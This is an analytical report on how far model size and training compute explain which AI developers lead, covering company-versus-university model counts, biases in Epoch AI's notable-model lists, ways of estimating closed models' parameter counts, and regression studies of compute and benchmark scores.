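Publication counts give a rough total of AI research by companies and by universities, though no such total exists for large and small models. In 2023 universities produced 84.9% of AI publications in computer science and companies 7.1%, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), part of a yearly statistical survey from an institute at Stanford University. Yet companies produced 51 notable models that year and universities 15, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). Companies therefore produced about 40 times as many notable models per publication as universities did.

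That ratio is too large to be explained by how many papers each side writes. The comparison is loose, though, because most papers don't introduce a new model and companies release some models without a paper. It also covers only who built the models, not how big they were.

### How a model gets onto the list

The missing failures are an example of selecting on the outcome, or choosing cases because they succeeded and then looking for what they have in common. Nearly all of the size data has this problem, and nearly all of it has the same origin. Ahmed and colleagues took their model sizes from a dataset that Epoch AI has since expanded to more than 3,500 models. Liang and colleagues took theirs from a list by the same group of researchers, and Stanford's yearly counts also use Epoch AI's data. Agreement among the three about who built the largest models therefore doesn't count as three independent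 confirmations.

The rules for joining the list have also changed. Our World in Data's *Annual number of AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2025) describes an older version that required a model to advance the state of the art and to be highly cited, historically important or similarly notable. For models from 2020 onward, the compilers found these conditions hard to judge and fell back on what they called a subjective selection. If someone applied the older rule strictly to Field A, the list would contain only the 20 record-setters, so every model on it would have set a record, whatever its size.

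Under the newer rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can count as notable for any one of several reasons, including setting a record, having more than 5,000 citations or a million monthly users, or having a high training cost. The cost threshold is $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher.

This means the list includes expensive models that set no record but leaves out cheap ones that also set none. In Field A, if all 200 large models passed the cost threshold and small ones got in only by setting a record, the list would have 202 models. The record rate would be 9% for large models and 100% for small ones. Small models would look far better than large ones, although they do far worse in the full field. The real list is less extreme, because small models can also qualify through citations or users, but it is biased in the same direction.

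When a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch AI also prefers to list the version that used the most compute. This is sensible for tracking the frontier, but it leaves out many of the smaller versions, which would make the best comparisons because they usually share a developer and much of a training recipe with the largest one.

### Talent, data and money

Even a complete list of models would not show how much a model's size helps it set a record. Companies with a lot of money can buy the chips for a large model, and they can also hire the researchers who know how to make any model better. Large models would then tend to hold the records even if their size helped little.

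Ahmed and colleagues' figures on resources fit this explanation well. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to companies, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Brookings notes that the share in the life sciences was between 30% and 40% over the same period. Companies also hired AI professors away from universities at eight times the 2006 rate. IEEE Spectrum (2023) similarly reports that 65.4% of new AI PhDs went to companies and 28.2% to universities, while the two shares were nearly equal in 2011.

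The difference in spending was larger still. In 2021 American government agencies outside defense allocated $1.5 billion to AI, and the European Commission planned to spend about $1.2 billion. Companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. The government figures exclude defense spending and all other governments, so the real ratio is smaller than these numbers suggest. But Google's parent company alone spent about $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019, roughly what the American agencies allocated in 2021. Companies also have data that nobody else can collect. For example, WhatsApp users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020.

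OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and four years later it created a company that could pay investors a limited return, saying it needed to invest more in compute and talent. The same money paid for larger models and for the people who designed them, so we can't tell from OpenAI's later records which mattered more.

Cottier and colleagues found the same overlap among companies. Google, OpenAI and Meta had carried out some of the largest training runs, and they were also responsible for most of the technical innovations behind the ten largest publicly documented language models of mid-2023. This is compatible with Liang and colleagues' result on novelty, because a company can invent widely adopted methods while the average university paper is more unusual. But the innovation count has its own selection problem, because it includes only methods that developers of very large models chose to use.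 It would miss a good method for small models.

Setting a record may also help a company afford a larger model next time, by attracting investors and job applicants.

The controlled experiments rule out the possibility that size has no effect. But the historical counts can't show how much of companies' lead came from size and compute and how much came from better people and data. Spending covers all of these, so the counts are a better fit for the claim that developers who spend more tend to lead than for any claim about parameters alone.

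New AI researchers may now be shifting toward universities. According to Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a secondhand summary of Stanford's survey, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the new graduates took jobs in universities rather than companies. If that is right and lasts, it could help separate the effect of talent from that of computing power, because universities would gain researchers without a comparable increase in computing power.

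### The counts up to 2025

Universities have not recovered in the yearly counts. The first two columns of figures below come from the edition of Stanford HAI's survey that first covered each year, starting with the *AI Index Report 2023* (2023). The last column gives the same year's total from the newest edition, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

| Year | Companies, first count | Universities, first count | All notable models, 2026 edition |
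|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 32 | 3 | 91 |
| 2023 | 51 | 15 | 119 |
| 2024 | 55 | 0 | 98 |
| 2025 | 87 | 1 | 95 |

In 2025, companies produced 91.6% of notable models. Joint teams produced five models and other organizations two. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together 44% of the total. From 2014 to 2025, Google produced 191, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the most productive universities, produced 26 each.

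The first two columns are a poor guide to trends. The 2025 edition listed 61 notable models for 2024, and the next year's edition listed 98. In the newest data, the number of notable models fell slightly in 2025, but comparing each year's first count would show a jump. Stanford HAI explains that Epoch AI keeps adding models, including old ones. Some must also have been removed, because the total for 2018 fell from 51 to 37 between the same two editions.

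Stanford HAI warns that the zero for universities in 2024 means only that Epoch AI had identified no notable university model, and that academic work can take years to gain recognition. A university model may have to wait for its paper to be cited before it qualifies as notable, whereas a company's model qualifies as soon as it has a million users.

The line between companies and universities also depends partly on definition. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* counts a model as joint work only if at least 30% of its authors come from each side. A model with eight company authors and two university authors would therefore count as a company model. None of this comes close to explaining a count of 87 to 1, but it means the exact percentages deserve little weight.

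Universities remain much stronger in research papers than in building models. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2023, 42 came from universities alone and 7 from companies alone. The company count was 19 the year before, and Stanford HAI links the drop to companies publishing less often and disclosing fewer details.

### Why nobody can simply repeat the count

That secrecy now affects the size data most. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive models. The largest published counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, while estimates of training compute have kept rising. Published counts omit many of the models most likely to be larger, so they don't show that models have stopped growing. Compute figures are hardly easier to find. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025)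 found that training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

Part of Ahmed and colleagues' work could still be repeated, because benchmark scores are still public and anyone can count how often companies lead. Companies' share of the ten largest models probably hasn't fallen, because nearly all the plausible candidates come from companies. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) includes a chart of model sizes that shows more of the largest models coming from companies than from any other group.

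Testing whether the largest models hold the records is much harder, because the sizes of closed models have to be estimated. Even estimates that Epoch AI labels "likely" can be off by a factor of ten in either direction, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. A model estimated at 1 trillion parameters could have anywhere from 100 billion to 10 trillion, and one estimated at 3 trillion could actually be smaller.

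Leaving out models of uncertain size would make the comparison worse. Epoch AI's charts omit any model for which it has no estimate of the quantity shown, and the companies that stopped publishing sizes now hold many of the records. A study limited to disclosed sizes would compare open models with one another and miss much of the frontier.

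## How large today's leading models are, and how their sizes are estimated

Outsiders can estimate the undisclosed size of a closed model from how fast and cheaply it runs, or from how well it answers questions about obscure facts. These estimates are rough. Two analyses of largely the same data differ by a factor of six on the size of GPT-5.5. The estimates and the published sizes of open-weight models together suggest that frontier models grew until 2023, shrank for about a year, and have since grown back to trillions of parameters.

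### How frontier models grew, shrank and grew again

| Date | Model | Developer | Total parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 117 million | Published |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | Published |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 1.8 trillion | Estimate |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 200 billion | Estimate |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 400 billion | Estimate |
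| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 billion | Published |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | Published |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | Published |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | Published |

GPT-3 was about 1,500 times the size of GPT-1, and GPT-4 was about ten times the size of GPT-3. Erdil calculated that if this trend had continued, leading models would have had nearly 10 trillion parameters by December 2024. Instead, the best models that month were probably several times smaller than GPT-4. The best open-weight models, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, had only 123 billion and 70 billion parameters, respectively, and both did better on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

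Alibaba's research academy had already trained a 10-trillion-parameter model, M6, in 2021, using 512 chips for ten days. M6 was extremely sparse, and according to TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, a commentary on a Chinese business site, even small open-weight models now beat it. The table leaves M6 out because a developer can set a size record cheaply if the model uses only a small fraction of its parameters at a time.

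Erdil attributes the fall in model size after GPT-4 partly to overtraining, distillation and the switch from Kaplan's formula to Hoffmann's. Long reasoning also favored small models, because a model that writes ten hidden tokens for every one the user sees has to run much faster than a person reads. Finally, developers had begun to generate training text with other AI models. Generating each token takes compute, so total training compute can rise while the model stays the same size.

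Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking, because the switch of formula could happen only once, demand was unlikely to jump as suddenly again, and better chips would make large models cheaper to run. He put an 80% chance on most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, having more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance on sizes then growing less than tenfold over the following three years.

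Models started growing again, though the growth took a while to appear in published figures. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, notes that Kimi K2 reached a trillion parameters in July 2025. Alibaba passed a trillion in September 2025 with Qwen-3-Max-Preview, and DeepSeek did so in April 2026, according to Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*. DeepSeek V4 Pro was still slightly smaller than GPT-4's estimated size. Kimi K3 passed that estimate in July 2026, with about seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B.

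Hardware had changed in the direction Erdil expected. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold a trillion parameters at one byte each, while a newer Nvidia GB200 rack has about 14 terabytes.

Whether the 80% forecast came true depends on the sizes of GPT-5 and Claude 4, which OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published. The best available estimate for GPT-5 is about 2 trillion parameters, but the plausible range extends well below GPT-4's size. The other forecast runs until about 2028. If GPT-5 has 2 trillion parameters, it would take a model with about 20 trillion to prove that forecast wrong.

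Erdil also guessed that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reason at length would beat models of 100 trillion. Existing chips could run a 100-trillion-parameter model, but at roughly $3,000 per million output tokens, which approaches the cost of hiring a person for the same task.

### Estimating size from price and speed

A model that is both fast and cheap is probably small. To produce a token, chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, which usually limits the speed more than the arithmetic does. An Nvidia H200 takes about 30 milliseconds to read its entire memory. If the parameters fill half of that memory, each token takes at least 15 milliseconds, so a user gets at most about 67 tokens a second. A model half as large could reach 133 on the same chip. Operators also serve many users together, so one reading of the parameters produces a token for each user and they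 share the cost.

Erdil used this reasoning to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for it and delivered 100 to 150 tokens a second. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 per million and reached about 55 tokens a second at most, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil used a model of serving costs, with an assumed price of $3 an hour for an H200, to calculate how fast and at what price an operator could run GPT-4 or scaled-down copies of it. GPT-4o looked like a copy about one-eighth the size of GPT-4, or roughly 200 billion parameters. Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

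The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer to a guess. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens and delivered about 60 tokens a second. A very well-tuned system might have run the original GPT-4 at that price, but without making a profit. Erdil assumed that Anthropic did make a profit, so Sonnet had to be considerably smaller than GPT-4. Sonnet also kept its speed when processing 100,000 tokens of text. To Erdil, 400 billion parameters seemed reasonable.

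Estimating a model's size from its price and speed requires knowing the company's profit margin, the type and number of its chips, how many users it serves at once and how precisely it stores each parameter. Outsiders usually know none of these, and the estimates can be misleading. Mistral Large 4 has 1.1 trillion parameters, about 40 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, but Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison page for open-weight models, lists similar prices for the two ($0.40 and $0.47) and similar output speeds. Someone who saw only those figures would probably conclude that the models were about the same size. Mistral's model uses only 52 billion parameters for each token, about twice as many as Alibaba's dense model, so price and speed are a better guide to active parameters than to the total.

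### Estimating size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates models' sizes from how many facts they can recall. A model can calculate the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it has to store a fact such as the year a small university opened. Earlier research suggests that language models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Picking one founding year out of 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, storing it takes four or five parameters. The number of facts a model can recall therefore puts a lower limit on its size.

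Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, compiled a sample of 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of difficulty, with 200 in each. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, and the hardest includes one about which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). OpenAI's GPT-5 generated 401 of the questions, nearly all of them easy, because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. For the harder tiers, Li took 557 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 about computer scientists from academic databases. The remaining 97 were manual or supplementary additions.

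Li then gave the questions to six models of increasing size, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and placed each question in the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly. The hardest tier contains the questions that no model answered correctly. Li dropped any question that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, because it was probably ambiguous.

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, tested 89 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Li fitted a straight line to their scores:

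A = α × log₁₀(N) + β

A is the model's score, averaged over the tiers, and N is its total number of parameters in billions. The slope α was 0.147, so a model with ten times the parameters scored about 15 percentage points higher. The line accounted for about 92% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.917). To estimate the size of a closed model, Li turned the formula round:

N = 10^((A − β) / α)

This gave 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6, figures that soon circulated widely on Twitter.

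### Why GPT-5.5 shrank from 9.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion

In a re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found that it didn't match the paper. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and a refusal scored zero. The paper said a model's score on a tier could go below zero, but the code raised every negative tier score to zero.

The floor at zero made a large difference because small models guess a lot and are usually wrong. Models under 1 billion parameters averaged about −0.39 without it and 0.05 with it, while models above 500 billion rose only from 0.51 to 0.57. Raising the small models' scores flattened the line, so a tenfold increase in size adds 15 points instead of about 28. On a flatter line, each extra point of score corresponds to a larger increase in parameters.

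Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. Roughly a quarter of the questions about computer scientists used a name shared by more than one established researcher.

With the floor and those questions removed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. The line also fitted less well, with R² falling to 0.815. Benjamin and Lawrence say they don't know how large GPT-5.5 is, and they present the 1.5 trillion figure as evidence that the method is fragile.

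Li has since revised the paper in response. The current version removes 89 ambiguous questions and no longer penalizes wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant. Using 93 open-weight models, it estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The slope is 0.159 and β is 0.242. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so its estimated size is 10^((0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159), or about 4,700, billion parameters.

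Li also reports what the revised data would give under other scoring rules:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | R² | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no difference | 0.910 | 4.7 trillion |
| 1 | Yes | 0.934 | 4.9 trillion |
| 1 | No | 0.830 | 1.5 trillion |
| 2 | Yes | 0.920 | 4.4 trillion |
| 2 | No | 0.723 | 0.97 trillion |

The low estimates come from the lines that fit worst, which is a reason to prefer an estimate near 4.7 trillion. The original scoring rule, including its floor, gives 4.9 trillion on the revised data, so the new rule doesn't explain why the original estimate of 9.7 trillion halved. Li puts the effect of removing the ambiguous questions at less than 5%. Most of the drop must come from something else, perhaps the different set of models used to fit the line.

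The new rule also has a weakness, because it scores a model that refuses to answer the same as one that doesn't know. Without extended reasoning, the estimate is about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. The later models refuse far more often, so their estimates are only lower limits, and Li doesn't think Anthropic's models are shrinking. Deducting two points for each wrong answer raises the estimate for Opus 4.7 to 1.5 trillion.

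When Li left each open-weight model out in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size, but some were far off. The method put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at 18 billion. Estimates above a trillion parameters are even less reliable, because DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Kimi K2 models are the only models of known size at that end of the fitted line.

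The two estimation methods can be compared on two older OpenAI models. GPT-4 scored 68.6% on Li's questions and GPT-4o scored 65.4%, which the current formula converts to roughly 620 and 390 billion parameters. Erdil's estimates are 1.8 trillion and 200 billion. GPT-4o is smaller by both methods, but it is nearly two-thirds of GPT-4's size by the first and a ninth by the second.

### Facts, reasoning and the "densing law"

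Li's results on open-weight models are more reliable than the estimates for closed models, because the sizes of open-weight models are known. The open-weight results show that factual recall depends on model size in a way that reasoning doesn't.

For mixture-of-experts models, recall correlates more strongly with total parameters (R² = 0.67) than with active parameters (R² = 0.41). Benjamin and Lawrence think this gap is exaggerated, because the active counts in the data mostly fall between 10 and 40 billion, a narrow range in which any relationship is harder to see. In the original data, using active instead of total parameters increased the typical error in estimated size by only about 13%. They still agree that a sparse model with 600 billion total parameters recalls facts about as well as a dense model of the same size, and much better than a dense model with 37 billion.

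Newer models also don't recall more facts than older ones of the same size. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. Benjamin and Lawrence reanalyzed the original data to test this result, and it held when they adjusted for developer and model family and when they changed the scoring. Letting a model reason before it answered raised scores by only 2.3 points on average, and it didn't help on the most obscure questions.

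Scores on reasoning tests changed much faster. Models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. On SimpleQA, another test of factual recall, they gained 0.03. These scores come from the developers, who may tune their models to well-known tests, so the gains in reasoning could be somewhat inflated.

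In 2024, Xiao and colleagues compared 29 open-weight models and proposed a "densing law" to describe this kind of improvement. They defined a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size, where the effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. A 7-billion-parameter model that performs like a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. They found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a model could match one from a year earlier with about a twelfth of the parameters.

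Li tested whether the law holds for facts. In these data, doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points to its score. If density doubled every 3.5 months, the figure Li uses, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month, ten times the observed rate. Li says this falsifies the law.

Benjamin and Lawrence think that goes too far, because the law was never meant to cover the recall of obscure facts. But they don't trust the law much either. Xiao and colleagues measured density against a family of tiny models they built themselves, and didn't adjust for some obvious alternative explanations. One is training compute, which the law ignores because it counts only parameters. Developers have been training small models on far more text than before, and that alone would make them better for their size. If this explains much of the trend, a small model that matches last year's large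 one may still have been expensive to train.

Both sides accept that small models have become much better at reasoning but hardly any better at recalling obscure facts, so they disagree less than the word "falsification" suggests. A developer that wants a model to recall more facts will probably have to make it larger.

### Size and rank in late 2026

The largest reported sizes come from press articles, and nobody has confirmed them. In August 2026, before GPT-6 came out, TMTPost repeated a rumor that it would have 10 trillion parameters. The article also put Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at nearly 8 trillion and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 3 to 5 trillion, without explaining the calculations. It isn't a careful source, since it attributes Mythos to OpenAI at one point and puts Alibaba's Qwen3.8 at 3.5 trillion, while Artificial Analysis lists 2.4 trillion. Chang says only that Mythos and the related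 Claude Fable are estimated to have trillions of parameters.

Li's test is too imprecise to resolve this. It estimates that Claude Fable 5, which TMTPost describes as a restricted version of Mythos 5, has about 3.5 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. That range includes both 8 trillion and GPT-4's 1.8 trillion.

The next table uses version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as it stood in November 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on version 4.3 of the index. The twelve open-weight models come from the firm's comparison page, which shows one model from each of twelve developers, and the table ranks them only against each other.

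| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Undisclosed (Fable 5: estimated 3.5 trillion) | Undisclosed | – | 1 overall (tie) in September, on version 4.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Undisclosed (GPT-5.5: estimated 4.7 trillion) | Undisclosed | – | 2 overall |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 | 1 of 12 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 50 billion | 35 | 2 |
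| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 | 4 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 | 5 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 30 | 6 (tie) |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 560 billion | 25 billion | 30 | 6 (tie) |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 | 9 |
| K2 Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | 18 | 10 (tie) |
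| Beam 1.0 | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 | 10 (tie) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 12 billion | 14 | 12 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open-weight model in the table by both total and active parameters, ranks highest, 11 points ahead of the next model. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation with the index score is 0.68 for total parameters and 0.47 for active parameters, where 1 would mean that the two orders are identical and 0 that they are unrelated.

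Most of that pattern comes from the two ends of the table. Among the eight models with between 501 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, the correlation between total size and score is close to zero. Mistral Large 4 is the second-largest of the twelve but only eighth by score, seven points behind a DeepSeek model half its size. Eight models are too few to rule out a modest effect of size, but other factors can evidently raise or lower scores a lot at that scale.

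Alibaba provides an even clearer exception with a model that isn't in the table. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* uses a different measure, the Progress Index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro again comes first, with 341. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model, with 2.4 trillion parameters, scores 318, while its Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 180 billion parameters (6 billion active), scores 320. On version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, the larger Qwen model scored 40, two points below GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters.

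The largest open-weight model has not always scored highest. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 52 on the version of the index then in use, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Kimi K2.6, with about a trillion parameters, scored 54. The largest model took the lead in July, when Kimi K3 scored 57, six points above the next open-weight model and behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

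What the index measures may partly explain why size doesn't predict rank better. By the weights listed in *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026), only 10% of the index directly rewards accurate recall of facts, and another 5% rewards a model for not guessing when it doesn't know. Most of the rest tests office work, coding and science, where smaller models have been catching up.

It is also hard to attribute Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead to its total parameters alone, because it uses twice as many active parameters as any other model in the table. For the same amount of training text, it would have needed at least twice the training compute. Raschka cautions that an index score can't show which choice made a model better, because training data, later training and the time a model spends reasoning all affect the score.

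## Statistical studies of released models: how much of performance scale explains

Twelve models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences between developers. With hundreds of models, researchers can estimate how scores change with training compute while holding the developer and release date constant. These studies agree that models trained with more compute tend to score higher, but they differ on how much of the progress at the frontier came from compute. One prominent estimate is 80% to 90%, though it depends heavily on the figures for two models, and a rival method gives about half.

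### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. Most came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models on Hugging Face. They used MMLU-Pro scores, adjusted so that random guessing counts as zero, and calculated training compute with the usual formula, six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

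A score can't exceed 100%, so more compute can't keep adding the same number of points. The study therefore converts scores into log-odds. If y is a model's score as a fraction, its odds are y / (1 − y), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while 80% has odds of 4 and log-odds of about 1.39. The regression is:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

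Release dates are divided into three periods, and the period effect is the same for every model released in the same period. The developer effect is the same for every model from the same company, with small, medium and large "other" developers grouped together. The model effect is whatever remains.

Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2. That lifts a score of 50% to about 69%, 10% to about 20%, and 90% to about 95%. The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a standard error of 0.19, so a model that starts at 50% could plausibly end up between 60% and 76%.

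The sample is also less varied than 809 models might suggest, because Hugging Face users often train an existing model a little further and upload the result. Mertens and colleagues found that 211 base models accounted for 770 of the leaderboard's entries, so many entries share an original training run.

### What a better recipe is worth

The same equation can express any efficiency gain as an equivalent amount of compute:

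compute factor = 10^(effect / 0.789)

Models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) have a period effect of 0.692 compared with those from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). A tenfold increase in compute has an effect of 0.789, so methods that spread across the whole field had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.692/0.789)). The middle period already has an effect of 0.702, so the regression shows no further shared progress after about the middle of 2024.

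Developers differ by more than that. Relative to small developers, Microsoft's effect of 1.407 corresponds to a factor of about 61. Nvidia's factor is nearly the same, while DeepSeek's is only 2.3. Among the ten companies the study names, the largest gap is a factor of about 27, between Nvidia and DeepSeek.

The evidence for this "secret sauce" is weakest for the companies at the frontier. OpenAI's effect is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692, so OpenAI could be anywhere from one-fifth as efficient as a small developer to more than 500 times as efficient. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as uncertain. Microsoft's large factor may partly reflect compute that the study doesn't count. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic training text can do, and notes that such text often comes from a larger model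 whose training compute isn't counted in the small model's total.

Even models from the same company differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. After adjusting for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

That spread gives a rough estimate of how often the model with more compute does better. If the model effects follow a bell curve, then of two models from the same company and period, the one with twice the compute would score higher about 63% of the time. With ten times the compute, it would score higher about 87% of the time, and with a hundred times, about 99%.

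For large models the odds may be lower. In the top half of the major developers' models by compute, a tenfold increase in compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds, which would cut the 87% to about 75%. But the study had to rely on outside estimates of compute for many of the largest closed models, and if those estimates are too high, the slope will look flatter than it is.

### Why compute can dominate at the top and matter less below it

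Across all 809 models, compute explains about 32% of the variation in performance. Developer and period effects together explain about 21%, and the remaining 47% is specific to each model. The researchers added the factors to the regression in every possible order and averaged how much each one improved the fit. Restricting the sample to major developers raises compute's share to 45%.

Compute explains a much larger share of the best model's score. By the study's accounting, it explains 77% of the score for Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top model in the last.

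The 32% measures how well compute distinguishes models from one another, while the 88% is compute's share of a single model's score in the regression. Compute could account for most of the scores of two rival models and still be little help in predicting which will score higher, if both used similar amounts. The 77% and 88% also depend on the baseline from which compute is counted. The published coefficients reproduce them only with a baseline of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. A baseline of 10²¹ FLOP would give about 62% and 84%.

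Measuring the change between two models avoids that problem because the starting point cancels out. The table shows the study's figures for two comparisons, one at the frontier and one between models that both score at least 15%.

| | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Change in compute | About 5,000 times more | About 50 times less |
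| Log-odds from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Log-odds from shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Log-odds from the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Log-odds from the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change in log-odds | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Shared progress adds the same 0.7 in both cases. At the frontier, this is small compared with the effect of a 5,000-fold increase in compute, which alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. Below the frontier, a developer who only wants to match an old score can use every efficiency gain to save compute. Shared progress cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5, and Nvidia's advantage over Google cut it by a further factor of about 10. Together they would have allowed a 75-fold reduction with no change in score. The actual reduction was 50-fold, so the score rose slightly. With small developers included, the compute needed to reach 15% fell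 almost 8,000-fold.

Some of that saving comes from how the study counts compute. It records 10^21.4 FLOP for Minitron 4B, which is enough to train a model of that size on only about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia could use so little because it made Minitron by cutting down a larger trained model and then distilling from it, and the study's total leaves out the larger model's compute. A developer training a similar model from scratch would need far more.

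### How much of the frontier result survives

The frontier comparison starts from Llama 2 70B, which was the best model of its period in the study's data but wasn't at the frontier. GPT-4 came out in the same period and used about 25 times as much compute.

The training compute figure for GPT-4.5 is a bigger problem. OpenAI hasn't published one, so the study used size and token estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which imply about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total would be between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make the study's figure 7 to 32 times as large.

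Other evidence favors the lower range. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, who described the project as "aiming for another 10x jump". Ten times GPT-4's compute would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a researcher at Epoch AI estimates that even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, twice the top of the range of chip counts for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI has also published a figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it infers compute for models like this one from their benchmark scores, so that figure can't be used to test whether compute explains the scores.

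Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the LifeArchitect.ai estimates are very uncertain, so they repeated the analysis without them. Compute was still the largest contributor among the remaining 793 models, of which DeepSeek-V3 was the best in the last period. But the study lists DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a calculation using all 671 billion of its parameters. The rule uses only the 37 billion active parameters, which gives a figure 18 times lower.

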